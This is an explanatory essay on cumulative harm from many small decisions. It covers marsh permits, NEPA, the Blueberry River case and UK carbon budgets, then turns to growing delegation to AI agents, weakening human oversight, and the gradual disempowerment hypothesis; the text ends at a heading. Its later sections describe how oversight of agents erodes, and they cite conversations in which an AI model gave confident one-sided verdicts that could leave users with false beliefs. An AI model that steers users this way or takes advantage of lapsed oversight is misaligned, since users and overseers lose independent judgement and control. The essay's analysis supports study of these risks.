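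People can compare the present with a fixed point in the past only if someone recorded what things were like then. In Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge*, a researcher warns that time can warp memories and that nothing can replace long-term, independent monitoring. Policy drift in the American minimum wage is easy to measure because the government publishes consumer prices every month. The chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide in the air on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, when it stood at about 315 parts per million. It has since passed 420, a change that no human sense could detect. Even that record has a gap of several weeks in 1964 because of budget cuts.

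Someone must also have the job of making the comparison, and enough time to do it properly. On the night before *Challenger*'s last flight, Thiokol's engineers had a few hours to make their case. Those in the discussion compared only the flights with damaged rings, whose temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later compared all the flights. Rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300.

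## How have other fields tried to control cumulative harm?

Good records can reveal a slow change, but they don't stop it. Environmental regulators have long dealt with such changes, because marshes, forests and air usually deteriorate through thousands of separate permits and purchases.

Kahn's phrase entered the field through a short article, *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982). Odum wrote that Connecticut and Massachusetts had lost almost half their coastal marshland between 1950 and 1970, as owners converted hundreds of small tracts. Nobody planned this, and he thought the public would probably have chosen to keep the marshes if asked. In Florida, people kept adding one more drainage canal, road, retirement village or well. Together these reduced the flow of water into Everglades National Park, worsened droughts and encouraged unusually hot fires.

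Odum had no poll to support his guess about public opinion, and he didn't say what people would have had to give up to keep the marshes. He proposed strengthening the higher levels of government and training scientists, planners and politicians to think about whole systems. He doubted that this would work, because federal agencies were slowed by their own bureaucracy and left decisions to lower levels by default, and politicians found it much easier to decide about one tract of land than to plan for a region. Scientists, too, won grants and tenure by solving small problems.

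Training is a weak remedy, since the families on the shared pasture understood the whole system and still added their cows. Connecticut had already taken a more forceful approach in 1969, when it began requiring a state permit to fill or dredge a tidal marsh. Losses fell to a small fraction of their earlier rate. But permits protect a marsh only if officials are willing to refuse them, and officials who judge each application separately may never find a reason to refuse one.

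### Forty permits under the limit

Suppose a county has 1,000 hectares of marsh and refuses any project that would destroy more than 5 percent of what remains. Forty developers apply in turn, and each wants 2 percent of the remaining marsh. The first takes 20 hectares and the fortieth takes about 9, so the later projects look less harmful than the earlier ones. The county approves them all, and 1,000 × 0.98⁴⁰, or about 446 hectares, are left. If each developer had asked for the full 5 percent, the county would still have approved them all, and only about 129 hectares would remain.

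If the county had added up the losses and compared them with the original 1,000 hectares, it would have refused the third project, because that project brought the total to 5.9 percent. The case-by-case rule also rewards developers for splitting projects. A developer who can't get permission to fill 8 percent of the marsh can apply four times for about 2 percent.

To stop the loss, the county needs to count what all the permits have removed and set a limit on that total, because a count alone is no reason to refuse anyone. It also needs to make a particular official responsible for staying within the limit, or every department can assume that another one is watching. That official must be able to stop the next project, however small.

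### Asking every agency to do the sum

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law in 1970, requires American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, such as building a highway, before going ahead. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body created by the act, issued binding rules requiring agencies to consider "cumulative impact". This meant the effect of a project added to those of past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever took them. The council recognised that serious impacts could result from actions that were "individually minor but collectively significant".

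The agency could then have approved the permit anyway. NEPA requires agencies to consider effects but "does not mandate particular results", according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). A court could delay a project by sending an inadequate study back to the agency, but it could not use NEPA to stop the project on the grounds that too much marsh had already gone.

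Agencies often didn't add up the cumulative effects either. Lance McCold and James Holman read 89 of the shorter reviews, called environmental assessments, that federal agencies announced in the first half of 1992. Only 35 mentioned cumulative impacts, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions. Most small decisions didn't get even a short review. In 2014 Congress's auditors reported an estimate that about 95 percent of federal actions under NEPA fell into categories that agencies had excused from individual study. The 1978 rules allowed this only for actions that had no significant effect, individually or cumulatively. Since 2023 the statute has required only that an action of that type normally have no significant effect, so a single permit for 2 percent of a marsh might well qualify.

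Reviews of large projects were slow. The council calculated that full environmental impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years, and final statements typically ran to hundreds of pages. That average doesn't show how much of the time was spent on cumulative effects, or how long the projects would have taken without a review. The delay also affected projects that would have reduced pollution, such as wind farms and the power lines that connect them.

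The 1978 definition lasted 42 years. The first Trump administration removed it in 2020, the Biden administration restored it in 2022, and in February 2025 the second Trump administration removed all the council's NEPA rules. Their legal basis was a 1977 order by President Carter, which President Trump had just revoked, and the council concluded that it might have no power to bind other agencies without that order. It received about 108,000 comments, most of them form letters, and made the removal final in January 2026 without changes.

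Meanwhile, the Supreme Court had narrowed the statute itself. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. A lower court had faulted the regulator for saying too little about the extra drilling and refining at either end of the journey. The Supreme Court ruled that the regulator could treat these as separate projects and leave them out, and it told judges to defer to agencies' reasonable choices about what to study. An agency must still consider its own project's effects, including those that occur far away or years later. Agencies may also add up the effects of separate projects, but courts are now much less likely to require it.

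Each agency now follows its own procedures, which the law firm Pillsbury describes as the main working framework. Some have dropped the requirement to analyse cumulative impacts. The Interior Department, which manages about a fifth of the land in the United States, did so in February 2026 when it rescinded more than 80 percent of its NEPA regulations, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*. The department moved its remaining policies to a handbook, which is easier to change than a regulation.

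### A court adds up the permits

The Blueberry River First Nations are an Indigenous community in northeastern British Columbia. In 1900 their ancestors joined Treaty 8, which protects their right to hunt, fish and trap but lets the government take up land for purposes such as mining, lumbering and settlement. Over several decades the province approved gas wells, pipelines, roads and logging across their territory. The community sued, arguing that the projects together had broken the treaty, even though no single one had. Earlier Canadian cases about treaty rights had concerned single permits or particular laws.

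In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), Justice Emily Burke of the Supreme Court of British Columbia ruled for the Blueberry River First Nations. By 2018, 85 percent of the area they claimed lay within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance, up from 73 percent in 2016, and less than 14 percent was still intact forest. Moose and caribou had declined. Members still hunted, but they had to go further and found less. Burke held that Treaty 8 was broken if development had significantly diminished their way of life, even if hunting was still possible.

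In her account, this happened much as it did with the forty permits. One office sold companies the right to underground gas, and a separate commission issued permits for the wells. Each thought the other was paying more attention to treaty rights than it was. A company might first apply for a well pad and later for a processing plant on the same site, and the addition would get less consultation than the original pad.

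Lindblom expected watchdogs to catch this kind of neglect, and Blueberry was a good one. It had been writing to officials about cumulative effects since at least 2012. They replied with template letters that referred it to other offices or said existing tools dealt with the problem. A watchdog can't do much if nobody who receives its complaints is responsible for the cumulative harm. The province also had a reason to leave things as they were, since gas royalties could bring in $100 million to $175 million a year.

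The province approved a policy on cumulative effects in 2016. Officials were supposed to assess the state of forests, water, grizzly bears and moose, but by the summer of 2020 they had finished only the grizzly bear assessment. A senior forester who was setting a logging quota found the policy hard to apply, and the manager responsible told a lawyer that it never sets thresholds for acceptable change.

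One provincial rule did limit total disturbance, allowing oil and gas companies to disturb at most 5 percent of a large old-growth reserve across all their projects. But the rule measured only the area cleared, not the effect on wildlife. The reserves were also temporary, since loggers could cut them on a cycle of roughly 80 years once the province had designated replacements.

The judge declared that the province could not keep authorising activities that broke the treaty. She suspended that declaration for six months and told both sides to negotiate an enforceable way to manage the activities' cumulative impact. The province did not appeal. Williams reports in *British Columbia reaches deal with First Nations in Canada's Montney shale play* that the province froze new well licences in the region's main gas field from June 2021 until the two sides reached a deal in January 2023.

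The deal limits new disturbance from oil and gas to 750 hectares a year. The Government of British Columbia's *Watch the Province and Blueberry River First Nations reach an agreement* describes this as part of a cut of about 50 percent from the years before the judgment. The deal also reduces logging and permanently protects some areas. The premier, David Eby, stressed that it was "not a cap on production" (BOE Report, 2023). Companies can drill as much as they like on land they have already cleared.

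A limit of 750 hectares a year would let companies clear only about 2 percent of a 3.8-million-hectare territory in a century. But the amount of land affected depends more on where they clear than on how much. A square clearing of one hectare in untouched forest puts about 31 hectares within 250 metres of a disturbance. If companies scattered 750 such clearings through untouched forest, they would affect about 0.6 percent of the territory every year. Next to existing wells, the same clearings would affect very little new land. The limit also slows the loss without setting an end date, so the total keeps growing unless land is restored.

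The limit has stopped some projects. In 2025 the Malaysian company Petronas asked to exempt eight permits from it, and Blueberry's council granted six exemptions but refused two because people with traplines in the area objected. Ordinary opposition has achieved much less. Blueberry River First Nations (2025) reported that in the two years after the deal, the regulator decided 1,238 applications in the claim area. Blueberry opposed 14, and the regulator approved 13 of those. A new well on an old site may need no new land, so the region's record gas production in that period doesn't show that the limit failed.

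The two sides were soon back in court over a plan the province announced in May 2024 for the Gundy area, which Blueberry's members regard as critical to their culture. According to Blueberry River First Nations' *Purported approval of land use plan under 2023 Implementation Agreement disputed* (2024), the plan removed the yearly limit there, and most of the council had never approved it. The Government of British Columbia (2024) describes the plan as a three-year pilot that does limit any development beyond what the planners had considered. The dispute concerns the same risk as the forty permits, since a plan can control where each well goes without limiting how many there are.

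Going to court was also slow. Blueberry sued in 2015, the trial ran from May 2019 to November 2020, and judgment came in June 2021. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Agreement with BC aside, 1000s of gas wells await Blueberry River* reports that companies responded to the case with a surge of proposals, which the province quickly approved before the judge ruled. People who expect a limit have a reason to act before it takes effect. In May 2026, as Bradley, Jones and Noble describe, the province announced $283 million over ten years for seven Treaty 8 nations to restore damaged land and revive cultural practices. Some of that money will repair damage that an earlier limit would have prevented.

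Few other communities could use this remedy. The Blueberry River First Nations won because the Canadian constitution protects treaty rights and the judge could compare current conditions with what their treaty promised. People who valued the marshes of Massachusetts, for example, had no such treaty.

### A limit that Parliament sets in advance

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 limits the country's total greenhouse gas emissions. It requires the government to set a legal limit, called a carbon budget, for each five-year period about twelve years ahead. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the level of each budget and reports to Parliament every year on progress. A named minister has a legal duty to keep within each budget and must have a plan for doing so. The original target was to cut emissions by 80 percent from their 1990 level by 2050. In 2019 Parliament raised the target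 to 100 percent, net of the carbon that forests or machines remove from the air.

Britain has met all three carbon budgets that have ended. The budgets are in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases.

| Period | Limit | Emissions counted | Below the limit by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008–2012 | 3,018 | 2,982 | 1% |
| 2013–2017 | 2,782 | 2,398 | 14% |
| 2018–2022 | 2,544 | 2,153 | 15% |

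This record is much better than the other two remedies' records, but the budgets are only partly responsible for it. The committee attributed much of the margin to the 2008 financial crisis, an accounting change and the pandemic. Power companies also had other reasons to close coal plants, including European pollution rules and a carbon tax. A limit that a country beats by 15 percent, partly because of a financial crisis and a pandemic, was probably too loose. Later budgets are much tighter, falling to 965 million tonnes for 2033–2037, and will be harder to meet.

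The count also has gaps. It covers emissions inside Britain, so if a steelworks closes and builders import the steel instead, the total falls even though the world's emissions may not. The first five budgets leave out international flights and shipping.

The Act gives no official the power to refuse a project because the budget is used up. In 2022, planning inspectors allowed Bristol Airport to grow from 10 million to 12 million passengers a year. They reasoned partly that the extra emissions were too small to affect the national budgets, and that keeping within those budgets was the government's job. The High Court upheld the decision in 2023. Every airport could make the same argument, just as every developer in the marsh could.

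The courts have instead enforced the duty to plan. In 2022 and 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting later budgets were unlawful, and ministers had to rewrite them. If a government exceeded a budget, it would have to tell Parliament how it planned to make up for the excess later.

A separate scheme does control individual steps for part of the economy. Power stations, heavy industry and some airlines must hand in an allowance for every tonne they emit, and the government limits the number of allowances. A firm without enough of them pays a fine and still owes the missing allowances. The scheme covers only about a quarter of British emissions, but no official has to judge whether any one tonne is significant.

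### Which functions were missing?

| | Counts the total? | Limits it? | Makes someone responsible? | Can stop the next step? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NEPA under the 1978 rules | Sometimes, one project at a time | No | No | Only until the study is adequate |
| British Columbia before 2021 | Partly | Only in some reserves | No | Rarely |
| British Columbia since 2023 | Yes, for land newly cleared for oil and gas | Yes, each year | Yes | Yes, unless Blueberry grants an exemption |
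| UK carbon budgets | Yes, with gaps | Yes, and the limit falls | Yes, a minister | Only through the allowance scheme |

Counting cumulative effects was the easiest function to require and the least effective on its own. American agencies and British Columbia both had policies on these effects for years, while approvals continued much as before. The two arrangements with a limit have changed more, but neither has a comparison group, so we can't observe, for example, what Britain would have done without the Act.

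A limit also needs a baseline to measure from. In 2005 the Council on Environmental Quality advised agencies that they could usually treat the combined effects of past actions as part of present conditions, without listing each action. This saves a lot of work, but it can build Pauly's shifting baseline into official practice by treating a half-empty marsh as normal. Justice Burke measured the present against the promises of Treaty 8, first signed in 1899, but she allowed for some change since then and refused to treat the question as "a mathematical exercise". Her judgment therefore set no numerical limit, and the negotiators had to settle on 750 hectares themselves.

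Britain measures its emissions cuts from 1990 because international climate agreements do. This makes its progress look better, since its power companies began replacing coal with cheaper gas soon afterwards. But the date is set in law, so ministers can't quietly change it when the figures are disappointing.

Limits also last only as long as people support them. The Conservative government that took office in British Columbia in November 2026 has inherited both the agreement with Blueberry and the dispute over Gundy. Waters (2026) describes its first cabinet in *B.C. Premier Lorne Doerkson unveils new cabinet, reshuffling key portfolios*. In Britain, only a handful of MPs voted against the Climate Change Act in 2008, and the Commons approved the much stricter 2050 target in 2019 after a 90-minute debate, without a recorded vote. In October 2025 Britain's Conservative Party, which had supported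 both decisions, promised to repeal the Act because of its cost.

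## Is more being delegated to AI, and is human oversight weakening?

Programmers and AI researchers hand over much more of their work to AI systems than they did in 2025, but in ordinary chatbot conversations, delegation has both risen and fallen. Experienced programmers approve fewer of an AI system's actions individually and interrupt it more often while it works. There is much less evidence about whether people would still notice a serious mistake.

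The amount of work delegated to AI, how much of it people check, and how well they check it are separate quantities, and one can rise while another falls. Suppose a bookkeeper lets an AI system pay 1,000 invoices a month, 20 of which are wrong. She checks half of them and spots 80 percent of the errors in that half, so she catches 8 errors and misses 12. The next month she checks every invoice, but so hurriedly that she spots only 40 percent of the errors. Her oversight has doubled if measured by the number of invoices checked, but she still catches 8 errors and misses 12.

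### How much do people hand over?

The longest public record comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Since February 2025 it has published the Economic Index, a series of reports based on samples of conversations with Claude. Software sorts the conversations into two groups, automation and augmentation. In automation, the person hands over a task and mostly accepts the result. In augmentation, the person works through the task with Claude, asks it to check something or tries to learn.

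According to the September 2025 edition, automation had overtaken augmentation on Claude's consumer website for the first time, by 49 percent to 47. The share of conversations in which people handed over a whole task with little further discussion had risen from 27 to 39 percent in about eight months. By November 2025 augmentation was ahead again, by 52 percent to 45. Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation rose slightly further in February, and that automation fell sharply among developers who connect their own software to Claude. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task.

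The website's figures may understate delegation, because programmers have been moving their work from the chat window to agents, AI systems that can act on their own by running code or sending messages. Suppose people bring 100 tasks to a chatbot and delegate 24 of the 40 coding tasks and 24 of the 60 others, or 48 percent overall. Then 20 of the coding tasks move to an agent, where people delegate 18 of them. Delegation in the chat window falls to 45 percent because fewer of the tasks left there are coding tasks, but delegation across all 100 tasks rises to 54 percent.

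That can't be the whole explanation, since automation also fell in the developers' traffic, where much of the coding had moved. But Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, breaks a job into many small requests, and the Index labels each as a separate task. The figures may therefore understate how much a programmer delegates by handing over an afternoon's work.

In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic also rated how much each conversation left to Claude's judgement, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, its agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people left more to Claude on the same kinds of task. For blog posts, the typical conversation in chat or Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session had a single instruction. The gap remained when Anthropic compared conversations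 that used the same model. Someone who switches to Claude Code may therefore hand over more decisions without choosing to.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat from mid-January. The decline doesn't necessarily mean that users became more cautious, because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have gone back from ambitious holiday projects to narrower work tasks. Duration is also a rough measure, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner.

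The steepest increases come from the AI companies themselves. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, were doing 3.1 workdays' worth of work for every workday of its research staff, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the agents' total was lower than the staff's. In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents finished research tasks without human help, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarised.

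| Time the task would take a person | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign, which could substantially change the overall success rate even if the agents stayed the same. From August to October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved watching a training run for problems but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A researcher who divided tasks evenly between the two would see 52 percent succeed, while one who assigned four monitoring jobs for every coding job would see 68 percent succeed. These figures measure delegation rather than checking, since a task that an agent finishes unaided may still get a careful review afterwards.

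At Anthropic, Claude led 26 percent of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. Some of the ratings behind the figure came from Claude. Anthropic and OpenAI employ the people who build these systems, so neither company's use of AI is a good guide to its use in hospitals or tax offices.

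### How much do people check?

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can let it act without asking. In the autonomy study, users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 percent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9 percent of stretches of work, compared with 5 percent for users with about ten sessions.

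Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee Claude. Newcomers approve each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers. Experienced users interrupt 9 percent of stretches, nearly twice the 5 percent for newcomers, but they still leave 91 percent uninterrupted.

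Interruptions are an imperfect measure of checking. About 32 percent of them supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude, but in 17 percent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the person already had enough help to carry on alone. The data also don't show when someone watches closely and sees nothing wrong. The comparison by experience is imperfect too, because only keen users reach 750 sessions, and they may have trusted Claude more from the start.

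The same study covered 998,481 actions by agents that outside developers had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. Claude classified the actions and sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. Approving each step becomes less practical as a task gets longer, so people check individual steps least often in work where a mistake may be hardest to foresee.

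The volume of AI output also limits how much of it people can check. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August employees' agents were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If that output doubled, reading it all at the same speed would take the whole week. As output grows, the share that people read must eventually fall, however conscientious they are. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor their agents, and in programming, human review of code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

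At OpenAI, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the six months to July. At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because Claude needed less help, because they were paying less attention, or both.

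### Could people still catch a serious mistake?

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people might not oversee automated systems well in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an article about factories, power plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge thought this arrangement undermined itself. Operators who no longer run the process by hand lose the skill to do so. They are also less familiar with its current state, so they need time to work out what is happening in an emergency. And even a motivated person can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.

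She also warned that early results could mislead. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand for years and still had that knowledge, but their successors would lack it. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice.

Bainbridge's argument gives good reason to expect a problem, but her operators watched dials, while someone who supervises an AI agent may be arguing with it all day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) contend in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents make the problem worse. Users have to get a job done while judging whether each step is safe and accurate, and the plans, tool calls and text they have to check arrive faster than anyone can read them. When agents constantly ask for permission, people stop looking closely at what they approve. Supervising agents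 also gives people less practice at searching for evidence and weighing alternatives, skills they need for a proper review.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in "Automation Bias in Mammography" (2023) by having 27 radiologists grade breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

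| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of the wrongly labelled X-rays wrong. Some of those errors would have happened without any suggestion. The experiment also covered only a few dozen images, so it can't show whether radiologists would learn to distrust a system that often misled them. But it does show that having an expert look at every case doesn't guarantee an independent check.

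Loss of skill is harder to measure because researchers have to test people without the AI after they have got used to it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues did this in "Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy" (2025), a study of four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one growth of a type that can become cancerous. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

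In the three months before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI (22.4 percent). The difference was 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI could have caused the fall. The clinics did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. When doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, lower than their own unaided rate before the AI arrived, although AI assistance usually raises detection in randomised trials. The doctors may have lost more skill in three months than the AI could make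 up for, but it seems at least as likely that the patients or working conditions had changed. A convincing replication would follow each doctor for longer, keep workloads similar and include clinics that never adopted the AI.

A randomised experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, "How AI Impacts Skill Formation" (2026), avoids that problem but addresses a slightly different question. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which a supervisor of AI-written code has to do. But people who had asked the assistant for explanations did much better than those who had let it write everything. The experiment concerns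 people who never acquired a skill, as Bainbridge feared for later generations of operators, and doesn't show that experienced programmers lose theirs.

In the June Economic Index survey of about 9,700 users, those who delegated the most felt that their skills were growing in value. This impression doesn't settle whether they are losing skill, because a skill can become more valuable in the job market while its owner gets worse at it. In a 2025 study of its own engineers, Anthropic raised the question of how they would maintain their technical expertise.

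People's judgement can also weaken in conversations that don't involve AI agents. In "Who's in Charge?", Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) used software to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for what they called disempowerment potential, the possibility that a conversation might leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really his own, or acting in ways that don't fit his values. For example, a person might ask Claude whether his partner is manipulative, get a confident verdict based on one side of the story, and send the message that Claude drafts for him.

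Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. They were more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Cases became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, but that trend comes from conversations that users chose to rate, which may not be typical. Users rated the potentially disempowering conversations higher than others, so a good rating is weak evidence that they checked the advice carefully. The researchers could mostly see only what might happen to a user, not what the user did afterwards. They also studied individuals, whereas gradual disempowerment is a hypothesis about whole societies.

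### Is it better to step in than to approve everything?

Experienced users of Claude Code may be supervising it better than newcomers. A person who approves every action gives most of his attention to harmless ones. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of its permission requests, and someone who approves that many may soon stop reading them. A programmer who lets the agent work, watches its progress and tests the result can save his attention for the few decisions that need it. Anthropic therefore advises against requiring a person to approve every action, and prefers to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene.

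Mitchell and colleagues agree with much of this. They also describe approval fatigue, and recommend that agents group related actions for review and ask for permission only where a decision needs human judgement. But they disagree with Anthropic about what happens to people who step back. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that these people are still watching, while Mitchell and colleagues expect their attention and knowledge to fade, so that they step in for obvious problems and miss subtle ones.

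One objection to that view is that people will adapt, just as they learned not to trust every search result. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and the person must follow its plan as it unfolds. The distinction is fair, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. Much of their evidence comes from older forms of automation, short experiments and programmers' accounts of their own boredom. None of those studies followed the same people through years of supervising agents.

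Stepping in works best when people can undo a mistake. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the agents' actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Requiring approval for those alone would produce about 8 requests per 1,000 actions, few enough for someone to read properly. But Anthropic had to judge each action separately and couldn't see how they fitted together. An agent might make a thousand changes to a program, each of which a programmer could easily reverse, and leave the team with software that nobody understands well enough to repair, without anyone having been asked to approve that outcome.

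The argument for stepping in is also strongest in programming, where people can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic acknowledges that checking an answer in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. A lawyer who hasn't read the cases can't tell from a well-written summary whether the agent left out the most important one.

People may at least be giving more attention to higher-paid work. In the June Economic Index, users had about 1.5 times as many rounds of conversation on tasks from the best-paid third of occupations as on tasks from the worst-paid third. This is encouraging, although users aren't necessarily more careful in longer conversations.

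### What would separate better oversight from weaker oversight?

Counting how often people reject an AI system's work can't show whether the system has improved or the people checking it have become less alert. Suppose a bookkeeper's AI system gets 10 percent of invoices wrong, and she checks every invoice and catches 80 percent of the errors. She rejects 8 percent of the invoices. A year later she rejects only 4 percent. This could be because the system makes half as many errors and she is as alert as before, in which case wrong payments have fallen from 2 percent of invoices to 1 percent. But if the system is no better and she now catches only 40 percent of its errors, wrong payments have risen to 6 percent.

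The most direct test is to plant errors and count how many of them people catch, which is one of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals. Airport software already does this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage and recording whether the screener notices. If experienced users who let Claude Code run without approvals caught as many planted errors as those who approve each action, that would strongly support Anthropic's interpretation. If they caught obvious errors but missed subtle ones, Mitchell and colleagues would have the better case.

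To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 80 to 70 percent, such a test would need about 290 planted errors in each group. Researchers should also assign people at random either to approve each action or to monitor and step in, because people who choose to monitor may be better programmers. Testing the same people again after a year, including on some tasks without AI, would show whether their skill had changed. The work should include fields where errors are harder to spot than in code.

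Employers could look for signs of weakening oversight in records they already keep. If reviews take no longer when the work becomes more complex, or get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, reviewers may have stopped reading closely. Mitchell and colleagues point out that timing reviews is also workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour to satisfy the measure. A reviewer who knows that his manager times him can leave the page open without reading it.

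A falling catch rate would weaken oversight but wouldn't always mean more damage. If the bookkeeper's system improved until it got only 2 percent of invoices wrong, she could catch 40 percent of the errors instead of 80 and still miss fewer, letting through errors on 1.2 percent of invoices instead of 2 percent. But if her firm responded by giving the system 10,000 invoices a month instead of 1,000, wrong payments would rise from 20 a month to 120. She would also be less ready for a kind of error the system had never made before.

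## Could many small delegations cost people their influence over society?

If the bookkeeper's AI system stopped making mistakes, her firm would no longer need her checks, and perhaps would no longer need her. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis holds that if most employers and governments reached that point, people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many ordinary decisions to adopt AI, even if each system did what its user asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the loss could be permanent and might even end in human extinction. The early premises have a fair amount of evidence behind them, but the later ones, which the catastrophe depends on, are mostly conjecture.

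### The power of being needed

The argument has five premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and consent.
2. AI can replace what people contribute.
3. Competition rewards the firms and governments that replace it.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.
5. People will be unable to reverse the change by the time they want to.

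People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people have even more influence without trying. Someone who wants coffee can buy it in almost any town because farmers, hauliers and baristas want wages, and he can afford it because somebody pays for his work. Wages have made up about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century. Governments depend on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and police can refuse to fire on a crowd. Ideologies also depend on people to spread them, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them.

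History supports the premise that being needed protects people, but slavery is a large exception. Cotton planters in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers and treated them brutally. People have this protection only if they can refuse to do what others need from them. Even when they can refuse, an institution may respond by making refusal less likely. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that governments often expanded primary schooling after internal rebellions, to teach children obedience.

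The second premise is partly a forecast. Earlier machines took over tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that the machines couldn't do. AI may eventually do that work too. So far, delegation has grown fastest among programmers and at the AI companies themselves, and replacing nurses or soldiers would also require capable robots. Workers might not be able to tell from their pay that this is coming. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Wages may rise at first because people earn more for the remaining tasks while those tasks are still scarce.

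Competition is the best supported of the five premises, at least for firms. If AI does a job well enough for less money, a firm that refuses to use it will lose customers to one that uses it. Employers also pay payroll taxes on wages but not on software. Students who expect a profession to disappear have less reason to train for it, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to automate. Each firm keeps its savings, while any loss of human influence falls on everyone, as with overgrazing on the shared pasture. A law that binds every firm in a country can keep those that employ people from losing out to domestic competitors, but foreign ones would still have an advantage. Governments face similar pressure from military rivals.

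### From one payroll to the voters

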